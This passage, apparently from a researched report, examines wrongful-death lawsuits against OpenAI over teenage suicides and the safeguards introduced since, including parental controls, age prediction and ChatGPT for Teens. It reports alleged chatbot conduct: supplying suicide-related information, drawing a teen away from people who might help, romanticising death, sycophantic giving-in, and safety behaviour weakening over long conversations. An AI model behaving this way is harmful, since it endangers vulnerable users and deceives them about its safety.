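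If ChatGPT is a product, California law gives the Raines two ways to show that its design was defective. They can show that it was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Or they can show that the design helped cause the harm, and OpenAI then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Memory and a friendly manner are useful to most people, so the Raines may do better by attacking the safeguards. OpenAI kept other subjects, including intellectual property violations, on its list of disallowed content, so it could presumably have kept self-harm there too. OpenAI's best reply is that a flat refusal is also dangerous, because it turns a suicidal person away. But ChatGPT could refuse to discuss methods and still keep talking with the person.

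Causation is harder for the family to prove. Jay Edelson, their lead lawyer, has promised to show a jury that Adam "would be alive today" if OpenAI and Altman had decided differently. That is close to the legal standard, which requires the family to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death and, generally, that he would not have died without it. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat the claim by themselves, because a death can have several causes and safeguards of this kind exist for people who are already vulnerable. But those thoughts make it harder to prove that he would have lived if he had used a more cautious chatbot. The logs record what he read and when he read it, which isn't enough to establish what he would have done otherwise.

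OpenAI's point about other sources bears on the same question. If Adam could find the information elsewhere, getting it from ChatGPT may have made little difference. The Raines' better argument would then be that ChatGPT isolated him from people who might have intervened, which no website could have done in the same way.

Foreseeability matters because American courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the link between someone else's carelessness and the death. A family can sometimes get past this by showing that the defendant could have foreseen the danger. The Raines have good evidence of this, some of it from OpenAI. ChatGPT referred their son to crisis help more than 100 times, and each time it had detected a risk. OpenAI's terms of use may also hurt its defense, since a company that bans the use of its product for self-harm must have thought that someone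 might try it.

The Raines' lawyers also point to an interview in which Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before they take their own lives. Altman gave the interview after the family sued, so it is poor evidence of what the company foresaw when it released GPT-4o in 2024.

### The request about the memorial services

In the dispute over causation, OpenAI asked the Raines for footage of Adam's memorial services, a list of attendees, and a list of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years. Edelson called the requests "despicable" and accused the company of "going after grieving parents".

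A defendant that blames earlier risk factors has reason to look for teachers, coaches and relatives who knew the boy. The list of supervisors would help identify them, and the attendance list might. It's much harder to see what a recording of a funeral would show about ChatGPT. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the day it filed its answer, OpenAI promised to treat such cases with "care, transparency, and respect" and acknowledged that they involve private information that calls for sensitivity.

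### More families, one judge

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, the two organisations that had represented Garcia, filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Cedric Lacey brought one of them over the death of his 17-year-old son, Amaurie. The other six concerned adults, three of whom had died. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause a federal case that also concerned an adult, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

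Lacey made most of the same claims as the Raines and added one for negligence per se. He alleges that OpenAI violated the California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide, according to the lawyers' petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The violation will be difficult to prove, because no employee wrote ChatGPT's replies to Amaurie, and careless design is not deliberate encouragement.

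The lawyers behind the November suits asked for a single judge to handle their cases and Raine together. They argued that all eight involved the same defendants, the same model and the same questions of law, and that separate judges might reach inconsistent rulings. OpenAI supported the request, but Matthew Raine and the plaintiff in one other case opposed it. The order doesn't give their reasons, but the Raines had sued more than two months before the others, and combining the cases could have delayed theirs. Tech Justice Law had helped write the Raines' original complaint but no longer represented them.

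Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. Other plaintiffs had sued by then, and his order covered 12 cases. He also put the cases on hold until a permanent judge took over, which stopped new disputes over evidence and new challenges to the complaints. Under coordination, one judge manages the cases, but the families keep their separate claims and can still have separate trials.

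OpenAI wrote soon afterwards that the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court to expect new cases. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a joint leadership team for the plaintiffs. It also names Microsoft as a defendant in the coordinated litigation. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits.

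Raine is still one of them, more than 15 months after the parents sued. No jury has heard the evidence about Adam's death, and published accounts of the litigation give no trial date. They also describe the question of whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as still open. Schulman's eventual ruling on that question will matter to all 33 cases. OpenAI may also argue, as Character.AI did in Garcia, that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. The petition predicted that defence and also said coordination would make a settlement easier to reach.

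### The case of Mathias Habib

One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father, Charbel Habib, sued in San Francisco on 14 October. Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. According to the complaint, the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. ChatGPT allegedly took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced bleak ideas unprompted. The suit alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March, and that it romanticised death.

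OpenAI could not easily use its argument about earlier risk factors in this case. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the allegations are true, the danger continued after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for ordinary users in February, because a later model almost certainly wrote the replies of late March.

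In other ways the case looks harder to win than Raine. A conversation about Stoicism is much closer to ordinary protected speech than practical information about suicide methods, and a court may hesitate to call a gloomy philosophical idea a design defect. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, the father points out that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. But eudaimonia, the Greek word for flourishing, is central to ancient ethics, and any long discussion of the subject would repeat it. The family's stronger evidence is what ChatGPT wrote after Mathias said he was thinking of suicide.

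### The states' suits

On the day Habib sued, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also announced suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states coordinated their suits and share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages, but each state filed separately in its own courts. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims.

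The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app and a promise to devote more computing power to safety research, which they say it broke. They also allege that it collected and used children's data without proper consent and did too little to check whether users were children. A mother and her two children had made similar complaints about data in a proposed class action the day before. Some of the states' allegations, such as those about bad tax advice, have little to do with teenagers, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

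A family has to connect ChatGPT to one person's death. A state suing under its consumer protection law usually has to show that the company misled people, but not that the deception killed or injured a particular person. The states can therefore avoid most of the argument over whether Adam Raine would have lived without ChatGPT, and use stories of suicide and delusion as evidence that the safety claims were false. Families seek compensation, while states typically ask for civil penalties and orders that change how a company behaves.

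The states' difficulty will be with the statements themselves. An age rating is fairly specific, and a court can compare it with what the app did. But the states also attack the claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", and companies often defend general boasts like this as too vague to mislead anyone.

The states also treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. The company's account of the April 2025 update points to a mistake instead. To prove intent, the states would need internal documents showing that OpenAI knew flattery kept people using ChatGPT and retained the flattery for that reason.

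## Safety and parental-control changes at both companies

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI described how ChatGPT should treat people in distress and admitted that its safeguards sometimes failed. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with empathy and refer suicidal users to a crisis line. Classifiers, which sort text into categories, blocked replies that broke the rules. Human reviewers looked at conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else. OpenAI mentioned no such review for users who might hurt themselves, and said it did not report those cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. If there was no such review, OpenAI may not have assigned anyone to read the messages from Adam Raine that its system allegedly flagged.

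OpenAI said its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through replies they should have blocked. It also said its safeguards became less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

### Why long conversations are harder to protect

In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The company did not explain the cause. A plausible one is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After hundreds of messages, the model tends to continue the tone and assumptions already established. The experiments with a stubborn, mistaken user found something similar, as models that had held out at turn five gave in at turn 25.

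More replies would mean more risk even if the model never got worse. If 99% of its replies to a person at risk are safe and failures are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 10% over 10 replies and 87% over 200. Keeping that chance below 1% over 200 replies would require about 99.995% of replies to be safe. The 99% figure is invented and real failures probably cluster, but a safeguard that looks excellent on single replies can still fail a heavy user.

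A long chat history also makes warning signs harder to spot, because a question that looks ordinary alone may be alarming after what the person wrote an hour earlier, or in a different chat the week before.

### Parental controls and routing

OpenAI promised parental controls on 2 September 2025 and released them to all users on 29 September. As OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains, a parent or a teenager invites the other to link their accounts. The teenager must be at least 13. Linking automatically reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. The parent can switch this protection off, but the teenager can't. The parent can also:

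- set quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable
- turn off voice, memory or image generation
- keep the teenager's conversations out of model training.

Parents cannot read their teenager's conversations. If software detects that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm and a small team of trained reviewers finds signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. The company accepted that there would be some false alarms.

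An alert can fail because the software misses the danger, the reviewers misjudge it or the parent sees the message too late. A more basic weakness is that parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts, and the teenager can unlink them later, although the parent then receives a notice. The controls are therefore least likely to reach a teenager determined to hide something from the family, as the Raines say Adam was in his last months.

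OpenAI also said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send conversations that showed acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently. By late October the company was re-routing sensitive conversations to safer models. Because this doesn't depend on parents, it helps adults as well as teenagers, but only when the software detects the distress.

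### How many users are in distress?

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". With 800 million weekly users, that comes to 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

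The 1.2 million figure measures how many people turn to ChatGPT in need, not how many it harms. It counts people the same way whether they were suicidal before opening the app, ChatGPT made them worse, or ChatGPT helped them. The number could rise because the chatbot had improved and more people trusted it. Estimating harm would require comparing these users' outcomes with those of similar people who used another chatbot or none. The figure also covers all ages, so it doesn't show how many teenagers are at risk.

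The estimate is also rough. OpenAI compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, then in a population of a million it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 sick people and wrongly flag 9,999 healthy ones. Suicidal conversations are less rare than that, and OpenAI gave no error rates for its own detector, but the example shows why small changes in measurement can change the total a lot and why a person should check an alert before it reaches a parent.

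The same post reported improvements in a recent GPT-5 update. OpenAI estimated that replies in self-harm conversations fell short of its standards 65% less often than before. On more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new model met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August version. The remaining 9% does not apply to the 1.2 million users, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. OpenAI also set the standards itself, and the clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

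### Age prediction and memory for danger

To decide who should get its protections for teenagers, OpenAI at first relied on the age people gave when they signed up. On 20 January 2026 it announced software that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the signals include how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage protections.

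TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that ChatGPT soon put some adults in the teenage version by mistake. These adults can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document through Persona, an outside verification company. Cases where ChatGPT treats a teenager as an adult are harder to discover, because the teenager has little reason to report the mistake.

In May 2026 OpenAI added two safeguards. One lets adults name a trusted contact, such as a friend or relative, whom the company may notify if its software and reviewers flag the user as possibly needing support. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the feature as optional. Several of the suits against the company concern adults, whom parental controls would not have covered.

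The other addition addresses danger that builds up gradually. A separate model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and ChatGPT can use in later chats if a serious risk appears. These summaries might help prevent failures like the 0% risk score that the Raines allege Adam's photograph received.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%", but doesn't give the rates before and after. If the share of safe responses rose by half, it was at most two-thirds beforehand, because a higher share would have risen past 100%. Yet in October OpenAI had estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. Both figures could be right, because users asked for self-harm instructions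 in the October test, while the risk became clear only over time in the May test, and a high score on one kind of long conversation is evidently a poor guide to performance on another.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI combined most of its protections for minors in ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features inside ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds that it launched on 18 August 2026. OpenAI turns them on automatically when a user gives an age in that range or its software predicts one. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reported that the features covered free and paid personal accounts worldwide, with full availability in Australia expected in September.

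OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The company also promised break reminders and extended parental alerts to cover eating disorders. Parents and teenagers can set Study Hours, when new chats open in a mode that guides a student through a problem.

As of December 2026, a teenager whom the system recognises still gets the content limits without a parent doing anything, while alerts to a parent still require linked accounts. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the aim was to make the chatbot safe "even if you don't use parental controls", according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). A new age prediction can also move someone from the adult version to the teenage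 one, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

### An outside test

The Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, tested ChatGPT with a set of prompts in July and early August 2026, then repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

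Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. That looks like progress, since a watchdog group posing as 13-year-olds had obtained detailed harmful advice in 2025, according to ABC News. However, the two tests used different methods.

ChatGPT was worse at referring users to help. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that after the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals testers thought necessary. ChatGPT also fell below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five most severe harms. Maxwell's TechCrunch article *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement* (2026) reports that break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in conversations of about 90 minutes.

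Alerts to parents performed worst. Testers using more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account could discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

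OpenAI objected that linking can take several hours and that much of the testing had ended before the controls were active, according to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026). This could explain the pattern, because accounts with weeks of history had also had more time to finish linking. But Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, replied that some accounts had passed the required waiting period and still produced no alert. If so, OpenAI's explanation is incomplete. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links accounts in response to a crisis may have no working alerts for several hours.

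The age test is also in dispute. Accounts registered to adults stayed in the adult version for many days, even after testers told ChatGPT that they were 13 and it acknowledged this. OpenAI said it deliberately uses several signals and can take up to two weeks to decide, with some weaker protections in the meantime. A single remark can be unreliable, since an adult might be joking or quoting someone. But OpenAI promised at launch that users who "state their age is between 13 and 17" would enter the teenage version automatically, and many parents would take that to include a child who tells the chatbot that she is 13.

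OpenAI said its larger data set showed that ChatGPT displayed hotline information to minors more often during the period. That doesn't answer the criticism, because ChatGPT can make more referrals and still miss a quarter of the cases that need one. But the testers' judgement of when a referral was necessary is debatable, and clinicians also disagree about such cases.

Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It also advised OpenAI on the original parental controls, which one of its directors called "a good starting point". Those ties would more likely make it lenient toward OpenAI than harsh.

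### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI went further and barred minors from its main product. It had released a separate version for teenagers in 2024, but on 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose "open-ended" chat, free conversation with a character, by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours of chat a day, and lower that limit over the following weeks. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reported that the company would offer them other activities, such as making videos and stories with characters. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the ban as in effect from 25 November.

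Character.AI combined its own age-estimating model with outside tools such as Persona to identify minors. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the age checks. The ban has one clear advantage over OpenAI's approach, because it stops minors from starting the conversations in which a character might say something dangerous hundreds of messages later. But a 14-year-old who passes for an adult can still use the full companion chatbot.

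According to the Illinois Attorney General, the attorneys general complained in their October 2026 bankruptcy filing that the limits were incomplete and voluntary, could be circumvented, and could be reversed by a buyer. The company later promised to leave minors' accounts out of the sale. That protects existing accounts and chats, but would not by itself stop a new owner from opening the characters to new users under 18.

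### Did the lawsuits cause the changes?

OpenAI connected its August 2025 post to unnamed "recent heartbreaking cases" and said it was publishing sooner than planned. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) notes that the controls came about a month after the Raine suit. But OpenAI said it had started building family features earlier that year, and credited advice from experts, Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The suit may well have sped up existing work.

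Character.AI attributed its ban to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) and *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) also pointed to the lawsuits. The ban came a year after Garcia sued and about two months before the company agreed to settle with her. The settlement terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they require Character.AI to keep the ban.

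No judgment in Garcia or Raine required any of these measures, and no court has ruled on the Raines' request that OpenAI verify every user's age. OpenAI's age prediction does much less than they requested, because most people can use ChatGPT without proving their age.
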